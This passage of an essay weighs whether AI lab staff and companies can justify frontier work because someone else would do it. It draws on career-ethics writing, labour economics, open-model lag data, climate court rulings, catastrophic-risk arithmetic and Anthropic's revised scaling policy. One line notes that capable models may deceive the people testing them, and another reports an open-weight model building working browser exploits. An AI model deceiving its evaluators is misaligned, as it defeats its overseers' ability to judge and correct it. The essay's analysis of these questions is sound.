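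Its general advice, in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, is that by default people should not take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. Weapons development is on its tentative list of jobs to avoid, so MacAskill would give George the same advice as Williams, largely for different reasons. One is that people tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans, particularly when they stand to gain money or status. Another is that harmful work has hidden downsides, such as damage to a person's character or to the reputation of a cause.

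The 80,000 Hours article allows exceptions. It roughly interprets the philosophical literature as showing that many people accept serious harm when the benefits are 100 times larger, though some require only 10 times and others more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, two to five times may be enough. The researcher whose presence adds 8,000 expected deaths would have to prevent 800,000 to meet the 100-times standard, which means reducing the risk by one in 10,000. Under the lower standard, she would have to reduce it by two to five in a million. She presumably does not intend the harm, so the lower standard may apply, but 80,000 Hours warns that all these figures assume she knows how large the harms and benefits are.

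In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders argues that people in this position should not rely on such estimates alone. Saunders spent three years on teams at OpenAI that worked on controlling systems smarter than people. He used to imagine himself as a 1940s physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, and then watched the destruction of Hiroshima. Plausible arguments about consequences supported both building the bomb and dropping it. He concluded that people should look for rules that work well even if they are mistaken or the people around them have misled them.

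Several of Saunders's rules would help to test a claim about replacement. He says that anyone who joins a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and should check that the rival really is close, so as not to "race your own shadow". Nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders suggests that benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, but only for someone confident that the calculation is not off by a factor of ten. He also says that staff should watch for signs that they can no longer keep to their principles, such as managers withholding important information from them, and that the safest default in that case is to leave.

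Saunders's own experience supports both sides of the argument about working in a lab. The first draft of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models left open whether the company would release a system it knew to be in the most severe risk category. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release systems in the two highest categories unless it could reduce their risk. That was an achievement people outside the company could hardly have managed. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left, so a safety-minded employee's influence may last only as long as she can tolerate staying.

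### Schindler's factories

MacAskill's example of Oskar Schindler, the factory owner who supplied the German army and saved his Jewish workers, is the best-known defence of taking part in something terrible. *Following in Schindler's footsteps*, by 80,000 Hours, uses the example to question the intuition that taking a job with an arms company can never be ethical, even to save thousands of lives and keep out someone more ruthless. His case shows that such a choice can be right. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, which most lab staff don't do. Capabilities engineers generally try to make their models as good as possible, and recruiters look for the best candidates.

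On Kutz's account, this difference involves more than the number of shells produced. If people's work reveals which project they have joined, Schindler, who wasted materials and protected his workers, had not really joined the army's project. His inefficiency makes sense only if he had another aim. An engineer who stays late to improve a model's scores can't easily claim to have a different aim from the lab's. Lepora and Goodin would probably still call Schindler complicit because he knowingly supplied the army, but he did not share its purpose and had an excellent defense.

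Schindler was also in charge, so he could decide how fast the machines ran and whom he employed, whereas a lab employee can usually be overruled. And he could see whether his plan was working because he knew the people he was protecting, while a safety researcher may never learn whether she has saved anyone.

Doing bad work would be a poor way for lab staff to imitate Schindler, because a carelessly built AI system may be more dangerous than a well-built one, whereas a shell that fails to explode is harmless to its intended targets. The nearest equivalent to Schindler in a lab is probably someone who openly delays a release because the system has not passed its safety tests. That person needs the authority to do this and a company that will tolerate the delay.

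### Salary, shares and self-judgement

An employee who asks whether she is replaceable usually has a financial interest in the answer. Lab staff receive high salaries and often shares in the company. Someone who wants to keep both has a motive to believe that the harm would happen without her but the good would not. She can seldom check either belief, so she may never have to give it up. 80,000 Hours mentions the "golden handcuffs" that keep some people in these jobs after they think they should leave.

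Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. When Saunders resigned from OpenAI, he found that the company used agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of vested shares, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it. This destroyed what trust he had left in the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

When Carlsmith announced his move, he raised the problem of shares, and one reader asked why he was comfortable accepting them, since he might lose a great deal of money if he evaluated Claude and said that further training was unsafe. An Anthropic employee who holds shares answered that the money did not noticeably affect such decisions, and that friends, status and a stable job were stronger sources of bias. Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence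 that it isn't there. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to be convinced.

Another participant had made a binding pledge to give half their shares to charity. This removes some of the personal temptation, but a donor still has a respectable reason to want the share price to rise.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that the shares could bias his judgement and could also make what was best for him differ from what was best for the world, especially if the question were whether Anthropic should drop out of the race. Refusing them would largely solve this, but the sum was large enough that he did not want to turn it down casually. He wanted some of the money for donations and some for his own freedom, security and family, and he acknowledged that not all of his reasons were altruistic. He decided to accept the shares for the time being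 and give them up later if his role or his view of the situation changed.

That leaves the decision about the shares with the person who owns them. Saunders thinks any high-risk decision should involve people with no such stake. An employee could apply this to her own case by asking friends outside the industry whether they believe her account of what would happen without her. A company could go further and pay its safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith was unsure what the best general policy would be, but he pointed out that if safety staff were expected to give up their shares without other pay to make up for them, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work instead.

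## How likely and how soon a substitute would appear

The replaceability defence depends on a forecast that someone else would build the system about as soon. The evidence for that forecast differs for a worker, a company and a country. It is a separate question whether the substitute would also be more dangerous.

### One more willing worker

Economists have a standard way of estimating how far workers replace one another. Suppose an engineer who could have worked elsewhere joins the frontier AI industry. The added labor supply lowers wages there slightly, so employers create a few more jobs and some people who would have worked in the industry go elsewhere. Together, these two responses must make room for exactly one person.

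Let d be the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%. Let s be the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of workers who leave when wages fall by 1%. In an industry of N workers, a wage cut of x per cent creates d × N × x/100 jobs and drives away s × N × x/100 workers. Together these must equal one:

(d + s) × N × x/100 = 1

So N × x/100 equals 1/(d + s), and the number of jobs added is:

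d/(d + s)

With invented figures of 1 for d and 0.5 for s, the engineer's arrival adds 1/1.5, or about 0.67, of a job. If workers can move to other industries more easily, so that s is 3, it adds 1/4, or 0.25. In both cases she partly displaces someone else and partly adds to total employment.

Replacement is complete only if employers hire a fixed number of people whatever the wage, so that d is zero, or if workers leave in unlimited numbers at the slightest pay cut. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* cites British medical schools as coming close, because the number of training places is roughly fixed. It guesses that a new banker or consultant adds less than half a job, since people in those fields can easily do something else. A new charity worker may add between half a job and a whole one, because people who badly want such work tend to stay when pay falls.

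Most employers in an industry won't respond to a single applicant, but one of them may be just at the point where slightly cheaper labour makes another post worthwhile. The formula averages over such chances, which resemble the small chance that Kagan's customer triggers the order for a whole crate of chickens.

Some employers do not seem to have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires every good enough candidate it finds. A person who joins such a firm takes nobody's place, and if she doesn't join, the firm has one fewer employee. A commenter named Paul replied that the firm must have set its standard somehow. He argued that as more people enter finance, each extra hire is worth less, so the standard slowly rises until someone who would once have been hired is turned away. That seems right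 over several years, but a slow change in the standard would not help a firm that needs a particular specialist within months.

A frontier lab probably has jobs of both kinds. A competent programmer and the people she competes with have plenty of other employers to choose from, which makes s large and her own effect small. A researcher who is one of a few dozen people able to run a very large training run is more like Jane Street's recruits. But nobody has good figures for either. 80,000 Hours found little research on the elasticities of individual industries. One study estimated a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at a single Norwegian school, and estimates for nurses at individual hospitals varied widely. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's post, guessed that in an ordinary job market one more worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

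Even at the low end of that range, a researcher who joins a dangerous enough industry is responsible for a great deal of expected harm. Suppose one full extra researcher would add 8,000 expected deaths. Allowing for replacement, a new researcher would be responsible for about 2,000 of them if joining adds 0.25 of a job, and about 5,300 if it adds 0.67.

### An apology from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours made replaceability popular among people who want to do good with their careers. In 2015 it published a correction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which describes two mistakes that readers were making. Some thought the harm done in a controversial job did not matter because somebody else would do it. The post answers that if the real effect is half of what it seems, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." Others turned down jobs at excellent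 charities because somebody else would do the good. Both groups were right that a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks, but they wrongly concluded that it is close to zero.

The post gives several reasons to expect a substantial effect. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Its first choice is likely to be better at the job than the runner-up, sometimes much better. And a runner-up who isn't hired goes to work for somebody else.

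If an engineer takes a job at Anthropic, the candidate she beat may well go to OpenAI or Google. She has then displaced someone at one company, but the number of people building frontier systems has gone up by almost one. An applicant who thinks only about the vacancy will miss this and conclude that she makes no difference.

80,000 Hours also admitted that it had added to the confusion by sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero, and by using this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised for that and for being slow to correct it. Todd had earlier insisted, in his comment on Kuhn's post, that the organisation never said such a thing, which shows how easily even people who know the difference can slip from the careful version of the argument into the careless one.

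The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* shared Glover's worry, objecting that the argument "has no moral limit to what it can justify". The economics does supply some limit, because having a willing substitute does not mean that all the work would get done. But that limit is empirical, so someone could still use the argument to defend taking a job with a truly fixed number of posts, whatever the job involved.

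The correction advises people who want to rely on replaceability to research their own case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An applicant to a lab could easily ask this. If the recruiter says the team has been looking for someone for a year, the applicant has good evidence that she is not replaceable.

### The distance between companies

A company's substitute has to build a system with roughly the same abilities. The best evidence of how long this takes comes from comparing companies' released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.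 When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both companies' newest models on 17 November, OpenAI's had roughly drawn level on the index.

In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and a little below the leaders at the time. Differences of two or three points mean little, since Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 within a few months. If any one of these three companies had closed in the autumn of 2026, its customers could have bought a model about as good from one of the others almost at once. On this evidence, a frontier developer has a much stronger case for saying "someone else would do it" than an engineer has for saying so about her job.

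However, the models have different strengths. Lee found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). For a particular danger, such as skill at breaking into computers, the relevant gap is the one in that skill.

Another possible substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a commercial model first reaching that model's score and the open-weight model's release. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind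 on release.

The 64-day figure for Kimi is how long an open-weight model took to match Fable 5.1. The 93-day figure is the age of the best level that open-weight models have reached so far, and it grows daily until the next release. Neither figure is a forecast of when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index Raschka used, compared with Kimi's 337. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

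Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The public tests probably understate the lag, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag even longer.

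A model six months behind the leader can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. So for some harms a substitute would arrive within months of the leader, and nobody could recall it once people had downloaded it.

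### If the leaders stopped

The lag in these figures is about three or four months, but it comes from a period when followers had leaders to follow. If all the leading companies stopped today, the rest of the field might slow down, and its delay in reaching any given point could be longer.

A follower has several advantages over a leader. It knows that a thing can be done, so it spends less on approaches that fail. It can read what the leader has published, hire the leader's former employees, and train its own model on outputs from the leader's. The leader also attracts money to the whole field, because its sales show a follower's investors what a good model earns. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability, and that investment follows real revenue.

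Some evidence fits this picture. In an earlier survey, Interconnects described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla analysed data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI models can complete, and found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open developers would probably not improve faster than better-funded rivals if they were discovering everything for themselves, though there are other possible explanations, such as a late start.

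A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let g be the follower's present lag, t the time the leader would have needed to reach some dangerous level, and r the speed at which the follower can advance alone, as a fraction of the leader's speed. The follower first needs g to reach the leader's current position, where it still has released models to learn from. It then needs t/r to cover ground that the leader would have covered in t. The delay is therefore:

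g + t/r − t

Suppose the follower is three months behind, the leader is a year from the dangerous level, and the follower would progress half as fast as the leader if it had no one to follow. If the leader stops, the follower takes three months to catch up and another 24 to reach the dangerous level. It gets there 15 months later than the leader would have, a delay five times the measured lag. If the follower would be just as fast alone, the delay is only three months. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast the follower would progress alone, and comparing released models can't show this because followers have always had a leader to follow.

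There are reasons to think r could be high. Much of what the leaders know has already spread, and AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building new ones. AI computing capacity also keeps accumulating, and according to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount added each quarter has been growing about two and a half times a year. A follower who needed two years to catch up would finish with far more chips than the leader had at the start. And if the leaders closed, their customers would move to the followers, giving them more revenue.

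If a leading company withdrew, rivals would also buy most of its share of chips at first, but over time manufacturers would make fewer. The formula for workers has a counterpart for buyers. When a buyer who would have bought one chip drops out, total sales fall by s/(d + s), where s and d are now the elasticities of chip supply and demand. In the short run factories can't change their output much. If s is 0.1 and d is 1, sales fall by only 0.09 of a chip and rivals buy the rest. Over several years factories can adjust, and if s rises to 3, sales fall by 0.75 of a chip.

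When only one company withdraws, the delay is much smaller because companies at a similar level continue, though it may not be zero. If the remaining companies lose the benefit of its ideas and advance at 90% of their former speed, progress that would have taken 12 months takes 12/0.9 ≈ 13.3 months, a delay of about 40 days. They might also slow down because they feel less pressure to hurry. But if they hire the company's best researchers and buy its chips, they might not slow down at all.

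None of this settles what a founder should have expected at the beginning. Scores from November 2026 help show what would happen if Anthropic closed now, after it has trained hundreds of researchers and its products have shown others what is possible, but not where the field would be if nobody had started Anthropic in 2021 or OpenAI in 2015. Each company may look replaceable today partly because it helped others become capable of replacing it.

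### A whole country

Politicians often say that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would build the same systems. The Chinese model Kimi is two or three months behind the best American model, which suggests that Chinese companies have most of the necessary skill.

Chinese AI companies have far less computing power than American ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures probably overstate China's disadvantage, because a company can rent chips in another country. Following closely on a small budget is also easier than leading on one, since the follower can skip the experiments that failed. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese companies would have to run those experiments themselves with the chips they could get. They would probably succeed in the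 end, but how closely they follow now is a poor guide to how long they would take.

The forecast also assumes that Chinese policy would stay the same. If American developers withdrew under a law, other governments would respond. Some might slow down because the pressure to race had eased, while others might see an opportunity. Because these responses are uncertain, a developer can't treat a Chinese substitute as a fixed fact, as George could treat the other chemist.

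### Later or never

People who defend frontier development often use evidence that AI will be built eventually to support a different forecast, that someone else would build it just as soon. In a 2015 email, Altman argued only that nobody could stop AI. Even if he was right, his starting a company may have changed the date. Almost any technology that is physically possible and very profitable will probably exist at some point, but when it arrives matters to the people who live before then.

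Delay itself is valuable if the technology is dangerous. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worth 800 million expected years of life, so three months are worth 200 million and 15 months are worth 1 billion, minus whatever good the technology would have done in that time.

A delay can also turn into prevention if circumstances change while it lasts. Suppose governments have not yet agreed on limits that would remove the danger, and have a 10% chance of doing so each year. A delay of 15 months gives them about a 12% chance (1 − 0.9^1.25) of agreeing before the system arrives. If the system carries a one-in-ten risk of extinction, that chance of agreement would save nearly 100 million lives in expectation. The 10% figure is invented, and the delay could also be wasted, or a worse government could come to power during it. Still, the claim that someone will build it in the end depends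 on nothing important changing in the meantime, which becomes less likely the longer the delay lasts.

### Coal, oil and proof

Judges have had to decide whether to believe this kind of forecast about fossil fuels. A mining company makes the same argument as a frontier developer when it says other mines will supply the same coal, and the economics is the same as for workers. If a mine leaves a tonne of coal in the ground, the price rises slightly, so other mines produce more and customers burn less. Total consumption falls by d/(d + s) of a tonne, where d and s are the elasticities of demand and supply. With hypothetical elasticities of 0.5 for demand and 1 for supply, consumption falls by a third of a tonne and other mines replace the remaining two-thirds.

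In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company asked the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales for permission to dig an open-cut mine that would have produced about 21 million tonnes of coal, mainly for making steel. It argued that refusing permission would not reduce emissions, because steelmakers would get their coal elsewhere. Under the invented elasticities, a refusal would have kept about 7 million tonnes from being burned.

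Brian Preston, the chief judge, refused permission. He found the company's claim that other mines would take this one's place speculative and unproven. He also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain project might cause the same one. A better economic study might have changed the first finding, which was about evidence. The second is closer to a moral principle, but Preston applied it to an uncertain substitute and did not say what he would have decided if the substitute had been certain. He had other reasons for refusing, including the damage the mine would do to the valley's scenery and community.

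The Dutch Supreme Court faced a related argument in *Urgenda* later the same year. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had won an order requiring the state to cut Dutch greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government objected that these were a tiny part of the world's emissions and that other countries would go on emitting. The court upheld the order, reasoning that each country is responsible for its own share and that every reduction helps because it leaves more room within the total that the world can safely emit.

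That mostly answers a different excuse, the one Glover's bandits used about the beans. The government came closer to the replaceability defence when it warned that companies might move production abroad, so that the emissions would happen there instead. The appeal court in The Hague rejected this argument in 2018 because the state had not substantiated it, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment. So the Dutch judges, like Preston, expected the party who predicted a substitute to supply the evidence.

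The same appeal court reached a different result in *Milieudefensie v Shell* in November 2024. Three years earlier, a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, including those from customers who burn its fuel, by 45% from 2019 to 2030. The appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but it set the order aside, partly because it could not derive a specific percentage for Shell from the available climate science. Another reason was that Shell sells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce, and could obey the order by giving up some of that trade. Other traders would then sell the fuel, and drivers would burn just as much.

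Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, had evidence that limiting the production of fossil fuels reduces emissions. The judges were not persuaded that limiting their resale would do the same. This time the lack of evidence counted against the side that denied there would be a substitute, because it was asking for an order and had to show that the order would achieve something. Milieudefensie appealed to the Supreme Court in February 2025.

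These rulings can be reconciled because they addressed different questions. Preston was deciding whether to allow a new mine, which the company had to justify, while the Hague judges were deciding whether to impose a particular cut on an existing business. The Hague judges counted replacement by other suppliers as a reason not to order the cut, but they did not hold that it made Shell's conduct permissible. They accepted that Shell has a duty and suggested that new investment in oil and gas fields might conflict with that duty.

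The difference between producing fuel and trading it has a rough parallel in AI. A cloud company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro is like a trader, because anyone can download the same model and dozens of other companies can host it. If the company stopped offering it, its customers would move within a day. A company that trains a more capable model than anyone has built is more like the owner of a new mine, because it adds to what is available. Unlike a mine owner, it also produces something other developers can learn from. The claim that a substitute would appear is therefore most credible for the companies that have the least effect on how fast the frontier moves.

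A frontier developer is also better placed than any critic to supply the evidence. It knows how far its private models are ahead of its public ones, how long its vacancies stay open, and which of its ideas competitors have copied. If it asks the public to accept a serious risk because a rival would impose the same one, it could at least publish its estimate of how many months its withdrawal would delay that risk.

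## The claim that a careful lab displaces reckless ones

The leading AI companies are now so closely matched that if one stopped, the others could offer much the same within months. A developer who relies on the equal-replacement version of the defence needs to show little more than that. Most developers want to make the stronger claim that whoever replaced them would be more dangerous. To support this safer-developer version, they need evidence about how fast each company can move, how careful it is, and how the companies affect one another.

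The claim is that the total risk of catastrophe is lower if the developer builds than if it refrains. This total includes the risk from rivals' systems and the effects of whatever rivals do because the developer is there. Even the most careful lab could therefore raise the total by making others hurry, and a fairly careless one could lower it by being a good influence on them. Amodei (2026) makes the claim in nearly these terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the theory behind Anthropic's founding was that the world would face less danger from AI with the company in it than without it.

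### Routes to a lower risk

A careful lab might lower the total in four ways:

- It could take the place of a worse developer, so that more careful people build the system that matters most.
- It could do safety research that requires the most capable models, and publish the results for rivals to use.
- It could set an example that rivals come under pressure to follow.
- It could help persuade governments to make every developer more careful.

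Only the first of these requires a lab to win. Amodei plays it down, explaining that by a "race to the top" he does not mean a sprint to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He relies mostly on setting an example. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his competitors' motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

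Amodei does rely on the idea of taking a worse developer's place when he discusses countries. In September he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The argument from research is partly right. Some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the tests, may appear only in very capable models, and studying it requires such a model. But a lab that trails the leader by three months has a better model than anyone had half a year earlier, and can do nearly all the same research. The argument therefore supports being near the frontier much more strongly than it supports leading. Outsiders can also do some of the work if a company gives them access, as Anthropic did with the evaluation group METR in the autumn of 2026.

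### A worse lab in its place

The case most favourable to the developer is pure displacement, in which there is room for one company and a careless one may fill the gap if the careful one stays out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful lab's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the substitute's carries 12%. Let r be the probability that the substitute appears if the careful lab refuses. If it does not appear, nobody builds the system and the risk is zero. Refusing is then safer whenever:

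r × 12% < 10%

If the careful lab's system carries a 10% risk and a substitute's carries 12%, refusing is safer when the probability of a substitute, r, is below 10/12, or about 83%. For a lab that is 95% sure of a substitute, the risk is 11.4% if it refuses and 10% if it builds, so building reduces expected deaths by 112 million. For a lab that is only 70% sure, the risk if it refuses is 8.4%, so building increases expected deaths by 128 million.

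Even in the best case, then, the developer needs to be quite sure that a substitute would take its place, unless that substitute would be much worse. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that things have roughly an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds quickly and about 60% if a competitor does. The risks are then 20% and 40%, so building is safer if a substitute is more likely than not.

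The lower a lab estimates its own risk, the less sure it needs to be of a substitute, so a small error in that estimate can change the result. If the careful lab's true risk is 11.5% instead of 10%, it needs to be 96% sure of a substitute, and the lab that was 95% sure has made things slightly worse without knowing it. Nobody can measure such a risk to within 1.5 percentage points. Another commenter on the same post expects Amodei to believe that the risk might be under 1% if his own company reached superintelligence first. That is a guess about what he thinks, but some founder may well believe this. If a rival's risk were 12%, such a founder would feel justified in building with only a one-in-ten chance of a substitute.

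### One more lab in the race

A new company usually adds to the field rather than displacing an existing company, at least at the start. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left it, so there was then one more company at the frontier. A new company does take some customers, researchers and chips that its rivals would otherwise have had, but it also attracts money to the field that would have gone elsewhere.

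Suppose that rivals are racing whatever the careful lab does, and that the outcome depends on one decisive system, the first that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Without the careful lab, the risk is 12%. If it enters and builds the decisive system 30% of the time, the risk is:

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 12% = 11.4%

The lab's system is two points safer than its rivals', but its entry lowers the total by only 0.6 of a point, because most of the time somebody else gets there first. Now suppose that its entry also makes everyone hurry, which adds one point to the risk of every system, including its own:

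0.30 × 11% + 0.70 × 13% = 12.4%

Expected deaths are now 32 million higher than if the lab had never opened. A lab that can reduce risk only by building the decisive system itself lowers the total risk if f × (b − a) is greater than h, where f is its chance of building that system, b is the risk if a rival builds it, a is the risk if the lab does, and h is the risk that the lab's entry adds through haste. With these figures, the lab lowers the total only if its entry adds less than 0.6 of a percentage point.

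Its influence on rivals can rescue the argument. If they copy enough of its safeguards to lower their own risk by one point, the total falls below 12% again:

| | Total risk |
|---|---|
| **The careful lab stays out** | 12.0% |
| **It enters and nothing else changes** | 11.4% |
| **It enters and everyone hurries** | 12.4% |
| **It enters, everyone hurries, and rivals copy its safeguards** | 11.7% |

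The break-even point is a reduction of about 0.57 of a point in rivals' risk. So when there are many competitors, a careful lab's effect on the safety of other companies' systems can easily matter more than the safety of its own. These calculations also favor the entrant because they assume that only one system matters. If every company's system could cause a catastrophe by itself, each additional company would add to the total risk.

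Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly and that its record still supports the strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that a company can run the race to the top from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei partly concedes the second point.

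The same kind of calculation shows how that could be right. Suppose the leader's haste adds a full percentage point of risk, and it persuades its rivals to cut half a point. The total risk is 0.30 × 11% + 0.70 × 12.5%, or 12.05%. A follower might build the decisive system only 10% of the time rather than 30%, but its haste might add just 0.3 of a point while it still persuades rivals to cut 0.4. The total is then 0.10 × 10.3% + 0.90 × 11.9%, or 11.74%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. But a founder who says the company must lead to have influence is claiming that the extra influence outweighs the risk from the extra haste, a further claim that needs its own evidence.

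Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's idea of the top in a "race to the top" is "woefully inadequate". If the best safeguards in use now would still leave a large risk, copying them is less useful, and the haste that comes with them is just as harmful.

### From Anthropic's risk to everyone's

Anthropic used to hold itself to a limit that mostly did not depend on what its rivals did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models.

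In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

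Anthropic's old policy limited the risk from its own systems. The new one also lets Anthropic consider how much difference its systems make to a risk that others are creating anyway, which turns the replaceability defence into a procedure. Anthropic calls this procedure marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively low given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems."

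When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave reasons that have little to do with replacement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were out before they finished. The federal government had done little. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any single company, since the research organisation RAND described its highest standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as "currently not possible".

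This last reason is awkward for Anthropic. If a company has promised not to build a system without a certain safeguard, and the safeguard turns out to be unattainable, the promise requires it to stop. A critic can say that an absolute limit exists for exactly this situation. Anthropic answers that it could have kept the old form by making the higher levels easy to meet, but preferred to admit the problem.

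*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, largely accepts that answer. It considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If rivals follow Anthropic's example when it strengthens its commitments, they can also follow it when it weakens them.

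### When Anthropic promises to wait

The new policy has an appendix of promises that depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it last updated its policy page on 2 December. The two strongest promises apply to "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

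If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If its rivals are careful, Anthropic promises to be at least as careful, and to delay until it is. This promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all the competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to do as well, and will not necessarily delay anything.

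In every other case it promises nothing definite. It says it remains free to hold a model back, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Those cases include the one developers usually have in mind when they give the defence, in which several labs are about equally advanced and at least one is careless.

In effect, Anthropic has written down when its own argument would fail. It would fail if no rival were about to build the system, because then no one else would build it just as soon, or if every rival were careful, because then no one worse would build it. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since few people who use the replaceability defence say in advance what would make them give it up, as Saunders advises anyone in a race to do.

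But under the appendix, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that there is no substitute, so it may go on when in doubt, which will be most of the time. The judges who heard the coal and emissions cases mostly put the burden instead on the party that predicted the substitute. The appendix can also permit building when the displacement sum favours refusing. A lab that thinks a rival is 70% likely to follow lacks clear evidence that nobody will, so it would not have to wait, yet with risks of 10% and 12%, refusing would be safer. In Anthropic's defence, the sum compares building with never building, whereas the appendix is about waiting, and a company that waits for three months gives up less than one that closes.

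The question became practical in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's progress and expectations and the second is about a single model. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model very soon, it satisfies half of the condition for the leader's promise. It is unlikely to satisfy the other half, because OpenAI's newest model is about as capable as Anthropic's, which would make it hard to find clear evidence that no competitor was close. Nor has anyone shown that every competitor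 has contained the risk. So at the end of 2026, the appendix probably does not require Anthropic to wait.

### Who decides whether the conditions hold

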